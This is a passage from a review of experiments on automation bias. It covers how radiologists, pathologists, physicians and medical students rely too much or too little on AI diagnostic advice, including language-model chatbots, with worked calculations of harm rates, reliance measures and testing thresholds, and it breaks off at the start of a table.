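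Many of the clinicians may not have known what to look for. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds were unaware that patients' characteristics could systematically bias AI. The clinicians also had little chance to notice the pattern, since each saw only three biased predictions, mixed with predictions from a sound model.

The experiment shows that clinicians follow systematic errors, and that one common kind of explanation does not reliably prevent this. Like the gauge experiments, it did not compare systematic errors with random ones, so it cannot show which clinicians follow more often.

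### How often wrong advice does harm

Two 2026 studies counted each time a pathologist changed an answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test may fail if a sample contains too little tumour DNA. The experts made the estimates unaided, then again at least two weeks later with predictions from a cell-detection model that the researchers had trained on breast cancer images. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

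The AI reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common method of DNA sequencing. Of 560 estimates made with the AI, 38 moved from the correct side to the wrong side when the AI's prediction was wrong, and 29 moved from the wrong side to the correct side when it was correct. By this measure, the AI did slightly more harm than good, although it reduced the average error.

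Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 harmful changes as an automation bias rate of 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% in Goddard's review. Their denominator of 560 includes many estimates that the AI could not have made wrong, because its prediction was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate among the remaining estimates must be higher. However, everyone made the unaided estimates first, and an expert who first estimated 24% might well say 26% on a second look without any advice. Some of the 38 changes may therefore have had nothing to do with the AI.

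The researchers also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has seen. They fitted an equation that predicted each final estimate from the expert's unaided estimate and the AI's, which had weights of 0.55 and 0.44 respectively. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw a prediction of 40% would typically finish near 29%, on the other side of the threshold. A 10-second countdown raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. Harmful changes were no more frequent with the countdown, but the estimates in those cases were further from the truth (28 percentage points on average, compared with 19 without it).

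A weight near one half can be reasonable, because averaging two estimates is the best policy when they are equally accurate and their errors are independent. The stronger evidence of a problem is that the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, although they moved less.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, found a large benefit and very little harm. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without the researchers' own model, PulmoFoundation, at least four weeks apart. The researchers randomised whether each pathologist started with or without the AI. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% with the AI, and all eight pathologists improved. The four junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points and the four senior ones gained 4.4. The median time per case fell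 from 95 to 76 seconds.

The pathologists produced 5,264 pairs of readings. In 477 pairs (9.1%), the diagnosis was wrong without the AI and right with it. The reverse was true in 32 pairs (0.6%), and the pathologist had adopted a wrong AI answer in only 12 of those (0.2% of all pairs).

The 0.2% is so low mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. It gave a wrong answer in only 120 of the 5,264 readings (15 cases, each read by eight pathologists). In 93 of those 120, the pathologist's diagnosis with the AI matched its wrong answer, but in 81 of the 93 the same pathologist had also been wrong without it. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without the AI. The pathologist may also have been right unaided in some or all of the 27 readings that didn't match the AI's wrong answer. The AI therefore caused harm in 12 of at most 39 readings in which it could have, or at least 31%.

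The overall rate of harm is the product of three numbers:

rate of harm = share of cases the AI gets wrong × share of those that the reader gets right unaided × share of those in which the reader adopts the AI's error

For Guo's trial, the rate of harm is about 2.3% × 33% × 31%, or 0.2%. The 33% is an upper limit and the 31% is a lower limit, but their product is fixed. If the AI were wrong ten times as often and the other two shares stayed the same, the rate of harm would be 2.3%.

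The 81 readings also show that the AI's errors often overlapped with the pathologists'. Unaided pathologists were wrong in at least 68% of the readings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% overall. When both are wrong, the AI may make a pathologist more certain of a wrong diagnosis, but it does not replace a correct one.

### How clinicians can rely on AI too little and too much

In Guo's trial, the AI was right 97.7% of the time, six percentage points more often than the pathologists who combined its advice with their own judgement. The pathologists therefore made many errors by rejecting correct advice, although they also accepted most of the wrong advice. The table shows the same pattern in other experiments. The figures for Gaube's and Guo's studies are calculated from their published results.

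| Readers | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: least experienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: most experienced radiologists | 82% | 46% |
| Gaube and colleagues: radiologists | 90% | 50% |
| Gaube and colleagues: other physicians | 75% | 38% |
| Guo and colleagues: pathologists | 93% | 22% |

A group that relied on the AI appropriately would score 100% in both columns. Every group scored lower than that in both, so a general instruction to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would raise one column and lower the other.

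In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not do so consistently. The researchers explained this by two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and they treated the two as independent although both came largely from the same X-ray.

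These two mistakes pull in opposite directions, as a calculation with odds shows. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of disease by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the patient has the disease than if not. When the pieces are independent,

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × *L*(own reading) × *L*(AI)

Suppose 10% of patients have the disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow with a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the probability of disease to 31%. The AI then flags the patient, also with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the AI detected something unrelated to the shadow, the probability should rise to 64%. If it detected only the same shadow, its flag adds no information, so the probability should stay at 31%.

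Suppose the radiologist always treats the AI's evidence as independent but gives it half weight, using the square root of its likelihood ratio (2 instead of 4). The radiologist then arrives at 47% in both situations, which is too low when the AI has found something new and too high when it has only repeated what the radiologist saw. The same habit therefore causes both under-use and over-reliance. To avoid both, the radiologist would have to know how the AI's evidence overlaps with their own.

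Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to correct these mistakes, it is usually better to assign a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have them work together. Guo's results suggest this is too pessimistic for some tasks, since every pathologist improved with the AI. But the AI alone was more accurate than the pathologists using it, so the trial does not show that combining them was best.

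### Why the results differ

Much of the variation comes from what researchers count as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with breast-imaging residents, counted any answer that matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. That rule would raise the count in Guo's trial from 12 to 93, because it includes cases where the reader would also have been wrong without the AI.

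The AI's error rate also has a large effect on the results. The AI was wrong in 2% of Guo's readings, 25% of Gaube's cases, 30% of Dratsch's test cases and 47% of Taib's. The results look more alike when they cover only cases in which the AI was wrong and the reader was right unaided. In Guo's trial, pathologists adopted the AI's error in at least 31% of such readings. In Taib's experiment, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. If the order of the sessions did not cause this fall, the AI led readers to miss nearly half of the cancers that it had missed and they would have found unaided.

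Experience seems to protect readers against false marks better than against missed disease. Kim's most experienced radiologists were almost unaffected when the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there, whereas Taib's readers, most of whom had practised for many years, found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. Many of Kim's readers assumed that the makers had designed the software to miss as little as possible, so they worried little about aneurysms it might not have marked. A reader who believes this will check the marks more carefully than the rest of the image.

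Prior exposure to the aid may also matter, but none of these experiments varied it. The Dratsch and Kim experiments began with a run of correct advice, which would probably increase trust. Taib's readers had little previous experience with AI. Regular users might learn where a product is weak, or they might become complacent. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

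Gaube's participants saw the advice from the start, and Kim's had to look at the AI's marks first, so neither group could commit to an independent answer before seeing them. Pesapane recommends that radiologists form their own reading before opening the AI's output, but these experiments did not compare that order with seeing the output first.

Taib and Rosbach always put the unaided session first, whereas Kim and Guo varied the order. Guo and colleagues also analysed the first session alone, before any pathologist had seen a case twice, and found a similar benefit from the AI, so repeated exposure to the cases is unlikely to explain the benefit.

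Finally, 40 of the 60 women in Taib's test set had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that a higher proportion of cancers can shift a radiologist's threshold for suspicion without their noticing. A screening radiologist may read hundreds of normal mammograms between cancers, and the AI will be right about nearly all the mammograms it leaves unmarked. Ordinary screening therefore resembles the gauge experiments with a steady aid more closely than any of the reader studies did, so readers could be less vigilant at work than in Taib's experiment.

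## Experiments with physicians who consult language models

A chatbot's advice differs from a mark on a scan in ways that could change how physicians use it. The chatbot gives reasons, which can read just as smoothly when they are wrong. It may also cite guidelines or papers, which physicians can check but which can make a wrong answer look well founded. Physicians usually choose whether to consult the chatbot. In experiments, they answer in their own words, often with a list of possible diagnoses, so researchers need experts to grade the answers. Sánchez thinks fluent language may make automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

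In most of the experiments, the researchers generated the advice beforehand, so every participant saw the same answer to a given case and could not expose an error by asking again. Chatbots' answers vary more in ordinary use. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o five times for the ten most likely diagnoses of patients with rare blood diseases. The overlap between pairs of lists (diagnoses on both, divided by diagnoses on either) was about 15%.

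### Errors planted in half of the cases

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when some of a chatbot's advice is wrong, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, later published in *NEJM AI*. They ran the trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, which covered writing prompts and critically evaluating the output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary references and recommendations from GPT-4o.

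In Lahore University of Management Sciences' study *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, researchers randomly chose 22 physicians to receive GPT-4o's recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, they planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to the study's registry entry, they wanted the errors to be subtle and clinically significant, but ones a trained doctor should be able to identify.

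Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. An earlier registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out the scoring. Participants named up to three diagnoses and earned a point for each plausible one. They could earn up to two points for the findings that supported a diagnosis, two for the findings against it, two for their final choice, and two for each of three next steps. A physician who chose the wrong diagnosis could therefore score fairly well.

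Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the final diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three, they lowered scores by about 28 points on each affected case. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT. If the errors did not affect participants who didn't consult it, they lowered the scores of those who did by about 40 points per affected case.

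Physicians in the trial were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. It also had no group without AI, and the control group received error-free advice. The 14-point difference therefore measures the effect of replacing some correct advice with wrong advice, not the net effect of giving physicians a chatbot.

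### Comparisons with no AI

A companion trial from the same Pakistani group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did measure the net effect. Among the 58 trained physicians who completed it, those with a language model scored 71.4% per case, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2), and the two groups took about the same time.

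That 27.5-point gain is about equal to the estimated 28-point loss on each case with a planted error, so a physician who received wrong advice may have done about as well as they would have without AI. The comparison is rough because the trials had different participants and the gain already includes the effect of any mistakes the model made by itself.

Other trials have found smaller benefits or none. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with conventional resources among US physicians and found no significant improvement in their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes gains in later trials of GPT-4 for patient management and of AI as a first or second opinion. It also cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians with a language model diagnosed more accurately on average than clinicians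 without one. The benefit varied in size, and the meta-analysis found a substantial risk that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

### Two measures of reliance

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded what each physician thought before seeing the advice. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks, answers questions and shows the passages it relied on. In this experiment, the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout wrote the answers.

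Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Nearly half had ten or more years' experience after residency. For each question, they chose an answer, saw CORA's answer and its citations, judged whether each citation supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

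The table sorts the 736 decisions by who was right at the start. It is calculated from the published totals.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 |

The two middle rows give the two measures of appropriate reliance that Chanda and colleagues used. Schemmer and colleagues defined them in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas:

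relative AI reliance = wrong answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right answers that met wrong advice

When the physicians' first answer was wrong and CORA was right, they switched to the right answer 110 out of 171 times (64.3%), a measure called relative AI reliance. When their first answer was right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer 31 out of 48 times (64.6%), which is called relative self-reliance. They therefore abandoned 35% of their right answers when CORA was wrong, close to the minimum of 31% in Guo's pathology trial.

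Although the two percentages are almost equal, physicians rejected right advice and stayed wrong 61 times, but gave up a right answer for wrong advice only 17 times. They had fewer chances to make the second error because CORA was wrong in only 92 of the 736 decisions. CORA alone would have scored 87.5%. Physicians who chose the right answer whenever either they or CORA had it would have scored 94.0%.

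Chanda and colleagues had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so they could not rule out that a second look explained some of the changes. The table suggests that it explained few. No physician found the right answer on reconsidering when the physician and the AI had both been wrong at first, and physicians switched to a wrong answer only six times out of the 473 when both had been right. Those six account for the difference between the 23 correct answers that physicians abandoned and the 17 they abandoned after wrong advice.

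Neither measure uses the 44 decisions in which the physician and CORA were both wrong, so neither would detect false confidence in a shared error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, finds that other studies use different measures and that research on their validity across fields is limited.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

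The physicians' judgements of the citations were closely related to whether they took CORA's advice.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician corrected a wrong answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept a right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who saw no support for CORA's wrong answer almost always kept their own answer. When physicians thought a citation supported the wrong answer, they gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question. A reader who checks only whether the passage is relevant can mistake it for proof.

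Apparent support was still a useful sign that CORA was right. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements in the left-hand column (84%) and 50 of the 75 in the right-hand column (67%). Physicians switched to the wrong answer much more often when CORA's answer had apparent support, but they would also have missed many corrections if they had ignored citations altogether. Even without apparent support, they would have been right more often if they had always accepted CORA's answer (50 of 75) than they were using their own judgement (40 of 75).

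The link between citations and switching may not be entirely causal. The researchers did not randomise the quality of the citations, and physicians judged them after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians who already doubted their own answers may have read the passages more generously than those who felt sure. The numbers are also small, and the confidence interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%. Testing whether the link is causal would require an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant and missing citations.

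### Reasons that help and reasons that mislead

A physician who reads a wrong argument might be persuaded by it or notice its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

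Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Accuracy was 5.0 points higher with a single diagnosis and 2.5 points higher with a list, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 in about 30% of the cases it got wrong. The rate was 25% to 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis and 63% to 80% for those who saw a list of five diagnoses, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was right. Spitzer and colleagues think that the list may look complete and so discourage physicians from considering other diagnoses.

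GPT-4's errors may explain part of the difference, because it produced a new answer for each format and so made different mistakes. It was wrong on four of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with the single diagnosis and seven with the first item on the list. Radiologists might have made some of those mistakes unaided. When the researchers kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

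Yu and colleagues had 28 physicians diagnose five rare blood diseases, first alone, then after seeing ten diagnoses suggested by ChatGPT-o1, and finally after reading its reasoning. The suggestions significantly helped recently trained physicians and specialists in other fields, but not blood specialists. The reasoning added no significant further benefit.

When ChatGPT-o1's list omitted the right diagnosis, physicians' diagnoses rarely improved, even after they read the model's reasoning. Yu and colleagues describe this as evidence that the model can mislead physicians. However, their main analysis grouped unchanged answers with worse ones, and a physician whose answer did not improve had not necessarily followed the list.

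In a study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a language model's explanations of wrong advice reduced laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%. Physicians' accuracy held steady, and resistance to the bad advice increased with clinical experience. Fluent explanations therefore seem more dangerous to people who know little medicine, and Spitzer's results suggest that such explanations can help experts. Citations may be harder to judge than explanations, because a physician has to work out what a source establishes as well as whether the argument makes medical sense.

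### Advice that physicians never saw

Physicians sometimes reach the same wrong answer as an aid without following its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. In April and May 2025, 13 family physicians from Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, 260 in total. An assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened to every consultation and produced diagnoses. The researchers showed the physician its suggestions in 140 consultations, chosen at random, and hid them in the other 120.

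The table shows how often the physician's first diagnosis matched the assistant's leading suggestion. The totals for right suggestions are calculated by subtraction.

| Assistant's leading suggestion | Visible to the physician | Hidden from the physician |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82.0%) | 47 of 73 (64.4%) |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (56.9%) | 19 of 47 (40.4%) |

Physicians' answers matched wrong suggestions 57% of the time when they could see them and 40% of the time when the suggestions were hidden, so seeing the advice explains only about 17 points of the 57. The adjusted difference was also 17.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so it could be due to chance. A simple calculation that ignores repeated measurements on the same physicians suggests that the experiment needed about 140 wrong suggestions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference this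 large, but it had only about 50.

The same figures give an estimate of how often seeing the advice changed a diagnosis. Let *m* be the share of physicians who would have matched the suggestion anyway, and *a* the share of the others who adopt it when they see it. If seeing a suggestion never puts anyone off it, then

share matching visible advice = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *a*

For wrong suggestions, *m* is 0.40 and the share matching is 0.57, so *a* is about 0.28, compared with about 0.49 for right suggestions. Physicians who would otherwise have disagreed therefore adopted right advice about half the time and wrong advice a little over a quarter of the time. These estimates are as uncertain as the differences used to calculate them, but they suggest that the physicians could partly tell good advice from bad.

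A physician's diagnosis can match the assistant's hidden suggestion because both make the same errors. The physician may also have influenced the assistant. Its only information was the conversation, and a physician who suspects a disease asks questions about it. Lopez and colleagues showed that models tend to repeat a diagnosis a clinician proposes, and one-sided questions might have a similar effect.

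The assistant also helped physicians include a correct diagnosis among the three they could submit. The adjusted share of consultations with at least one correct diagnosis rose from 62.3% to 74.6%, an increase of 12.3 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). This measure is easier to improve than the accuracy of the first diagnosis, because physicians could add the assistant's suggestion to their list without giving up their own. The increase for the first diagnosis was 9.2 points and was not statistically significant.

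Cusacovich and colleagues chose difficult cases and did not let physicians look anything up, so the benefit in ordinary practice may be smaller. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The assistant seemed to improve performance by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and worsen it by 8 points on the easiest quarter. But the researchers defined difficulty by how the physicians without AI performed in the same experiment. Cases that those physicians got wrong by chance would count as hard and make the assistant look helpful, and cases they got right by chance would count as easy and make it look harmful.

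### Medical students

Medical students have less knowledge than physicians to draw on when questioning an AI's answer. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, asked 185 second-year medical students to rank possible diagnoses for one case before and after using a custom-built chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Chanda's physicians, by comparison, corrected almost five answers for each one they made worse. The students who did worst initially improved the most.

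Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because the AI may well have influenced both groups strongly, and a high rating does not mean a student thought the influence was good. The experiment also had no group that ranked the diagnoses twice without AI.

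Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomised 111 students who had not yet begun clinical training to receive correct explanations, misleading explanations or, as a comparison group, none. Misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly raise it.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* tested more advanced students in a trial with 68 participants. Those with a language model chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with the model were right and none of the others were. When hardly anyone knows the answer unaided, a usually correct model can help a lot, and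 there are few people it could mislead who would otherwise have been right.

### What stronger models might change

Newer models have since surpassed those used in all of the physician experiments described here. Chanda and colleagues also tested CORA without physicians. It answered 93.0% of exam questions correctly when GPT-5 wrote the answers. On recent case reports with no multiple-choice options, it was right 80.5% of the time with GPT-5 and 62.2% with Llama 4.

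Reducing a model's error rate may not reduce harm if physicians come to trust the model more. In the reader experiment, CORA was wrong in 12.5% of decisions. Physicians had been right in 52% of those decisions and gave up the right answer in 35% of the cases where they had been right, so harm occurred in 2.3% of all decisions. If the model were wrong in only 7% of decisions and the other two shares stayed the same, the harm rate would fall to 1.3%. But if physicians also became more trusting and gave up 65% of their right answers, it would be 2.4%, slightly higher than before.

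Physicians might trust a more accurate model more because they would have fewer chances to learn to doubt it. At the rates in Chanda's experiment, a physician is right while the model is wrong about once in 15 questions. If the model had a 7% error rate, that would happen about once in 27 questions, and the physician would learn from it only by finding out the true diagnosis. The gauge experiments give some reason to question this prediction, since people whose computer failed often were no better at catching its failures than people whose computer failed less. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a way to reduce over-reliance on the newer ChatGPT-5.1 but did not compare a stronger model with a weaker one.

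Physicians also lose more by rejecting correct advice when the model is better. According to Medical Economics, a *JAMA* essay argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms physicians alone, it also outperforms physicians who use it. Several of these experiments fit that pattern. The model alone beat the physicians who used it by 11.5 points in the Pakistani companion trial, and GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of Spitzer's radiologists. In both experiments, someone had already collected and written down the relevant facts. Cusacovich and colleagues had physicians question the patient themselves and found no significant difference between the assistant alone and the physicians who used it, although their experiment was too small to rule out a large difference.

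## Experiments on confidence and test ordering

Most experiments with physicians score their diagnoses, but the tests that physicians order also affect patients. Whether a physician orders a test depends on confidence as well as diagnosis, because a physician who is nearly certain that a patient does or doesn't have a disease has little reason to investigate further.

### The testing and treatment thresholds

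In 1980 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a model of the decision to test or treat. A doctor can do nothing, order a test and treat only if it is positive, or treat without testing. The best choice depends on the probability that the patient has the disease. Below the testing threshold, disease is so unlikely that the test is not worth its harm and cost. Above the treatment threshold, disease is so likely that the doctor should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile between the two thresholds.

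Let *B* be the net benefit of treating a sick patient, *C* the net harm of treating a healthy one, and *T* the harm and cost of the test, all in the same units. The average value of testing is

*p* × sensitivity × *B* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) × *C* − *T*

Doing nothing has a value of 0, and treating at once has a value of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. The thresholds are the values of *p* at which testing is exactly as good as each alternative:

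testing threshold = ((1 − specificity) × *C* + *T*) ÷ ((1 − specificity) × *C* + sensitivity × *B*)

treatment threshold = (specificity × *C* − *T*) ÷ (specificity × *C* + (1 − sensitivity) × *B*)

Suppose a follow-up test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, treating a sick patient adds 100 units of benefit, treating a healthy one subtracts 10, and testing subtracts 3. The testing threshold is then 3.9% and the treatment threshold is 33%.

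In the earlier example, 2% of the 1,000 patients had the disease, so a doctor without an aid should test none of them. A patient flagged by the aid has a 15.5% chance of disease, which is between the thresholds. Testing all 116 flagged patients is therefore worthwhile, even though 98 of them are healthy.

Over-testing occurs when a doctor wrongly places a patient between the thresholds. For example, a hospital's audit might show that the aid flags everyone with a certain harmless scar. A flag would add no information about these patients, so their chance of disease would still be 2%. A doctor who ignores the audit and assumes it is 15.5% would order tests that are not worthwhile.

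Wrong advice can also lead a clinician to skip a test the patient needs. If symptoms suggest a 20% chance of disease and the aid reports no disease, the calculated chance falls to 2.7%, below the testing threshold. That estimate is reasonable if the aid's usual accuracy applies, but if the aid always misses this form of the disease, the chance is still 20% and the patient should have the test.

False confidence can also reduce testing. A doctor who thinks a flagged patient has a 90% chance of disease will skip the follow-up test and treat immediately. The 98 healthy patients would then receive an unnecessary treatment instead of an unnecessary test.

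### Running the aid again

A doctor who doubts a flag may enter the case again. The table shows what would happen to the 98 healthy and 18 sick patients the aid flagged the first time.

| | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients flagged again | about 10 | 98 |
| Sick patients flagged again | about 16 | 18 |
| Chance of disease after two flags | 62% | 15.5% |

If the errors are random, the second run clears all but about 10 of the healthy patients. If a patient is flagged and then cleared, the chance of disease returns to 2%, so the doctor can safely skip the test. If the errors are systematic, the second run clears nobody and the chance of disease remains 15.5%.

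A doctor who mistakes a systematic error for a random one will think two flags mean a 62% chance of disease. This is above the treatment threshold, so the doctor will treat all 116 patients without testing them. If the doctor had tested them first, he or she would have treated only about 5 of the 98 healthy patients, but the test would have missed about 2 of the 18 sick ones.

With a rarer disease, the same mistake causes over-testing. If only 0.2% of patients have the disease, one flag raises the chance to 1.8%, which is too low to justify the test. Two independent flags would raise it to 14%. A doctor who runs a perfectly consistent aid twice and treats the answers as independent would therefore unnecessarily test about 100 healthy people in every 1,000.

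No experiment described here gave clinicians this choice, but *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) tested for a similar mistake. In late 2025 the researchers surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians about invented patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the chance of infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics, both before and after seeing a test result. In the last three cases they saw two results that always agreed, one from a urine dipstick and one from a hypothetical AI tool.

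The researchers told some physicians that the AI tool had already used the dipstick result in its prediction, so the dipstick added little or no new information. A note on every screen reminded these physicians of the overlap. The researchers told the other physicians that the AI had not used the dipstick, so the two results were separate evidence.

The two groups' changes in their estimates differed by only 0.2 percentage points, whereas correct use of the information would have produced a difference of 7.3 points. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of infection, and the AI result and the dipstick have likelihood ratios of 2 and 1.4. The AI result raises the chance to 33%. A physician who also counts the redundant dipstick will arrive at 41%.

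This mistake seems to have affected treatment. When physicians saw a positive AI result alone, they prescribed antibiotics in 8% of cases with mild symptoms. When the same physicians later saw the redundant positive dipstick as well, the rate roughly doubled, rising by 8.4 points. This comparison uses only 130 decisions by 80 physicians, and the cases with two results always came last, so practice or fatigue may have contributed. The survey also asked whether physicians would send the urine for further testing, but Huang and colleagues' main comparisons covered only beliefs and prescriptions.

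### Confidence after right and wrong advice

Researchers often ask clinicians to rate their confidence on a scale before and after they see advice. These ratings can show that confidence has risen but not that it is too high, because "5 out of 6" does not correspond to any particular chance of being right. Other researchers ask for probabilities, which they can compare with how often clinicians are right.

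*Calibrating Reliance*, a paper by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reports the largest set of experiments with confidence ratings. It combines six studies with more than 300 medical professionals. Twelve radiologists read knee MRI scans, seven orthopaedic specialists looked for fractures on spinal X-rays, 21 people read ECGs, and 274 took part in three studies of endoscopy. Participants recorded a diagnosis and a confidence rating from 1 to 6, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis and rating. The AI was about 80% accurate in most of the studies.

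Accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points in the pooled results, although the abstract gives 2. It rose even in two studies where the AI was less accurate than the average participant. Confidence rose by 2.8 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.6) across the five studies that measured it. Cabitza and colleagues do not report confidence separately for right and wrong advice. Some or all of the increase in confidence may have been justified, since participants also became more accurate.

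Participants under-relied on the AI more often than they over-relied on it. They kept their first answer 72% of the time when the AI disagreed with it. The published odds ratios imply that they gave up a right answer in about 15% to 20% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 35% for physicians in Chanda's dermatology study. They also kept a wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time when the AI was right, compared with 36% in Chanda's study.

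The paper also reports an appropriate reliance score of 28%, which it classifies as poor. This score is not the share of good decisions, because when the participant and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate reliance only if the participant's confidence goes up. Someone who is already certain of a right answer cannot become more confident, so a sensible decision to keep it lowers the score.

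Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, distinguish right advice from wrong advice. They asked 257 medical students in China to choose medicines for 15 written cases. For each case, students divided 100 percentage points among five medicines, saw GPT-4o's advice and divided the points again. The payment rules rewarded students for stating their true beliefs. GPT-4o answered 73.4% of the full question bank correctly, and the students had scored 61.7% on a separate test without its help. Half the students saw an explanation with each piece of advice.

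The researchers measured confidence by squaring the probability a student put on each medicine and adding the squares. A student who put 80% on one medicine and 20% on another would score 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. If those probabilities were correct, 68% would also be the average probability the student put on the right medicine, because the student would have put 80% on it in four cases out of five and 20% in the fifth. Students have false confidence if their average confidence is higher than the average probability they put on the right medicine.

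The table makes this comparison. The last two rows' accuracy figures and all of the differences are calculated from the published averages.

| Advice | Explanation | Confidence | Probability on the right medicine | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
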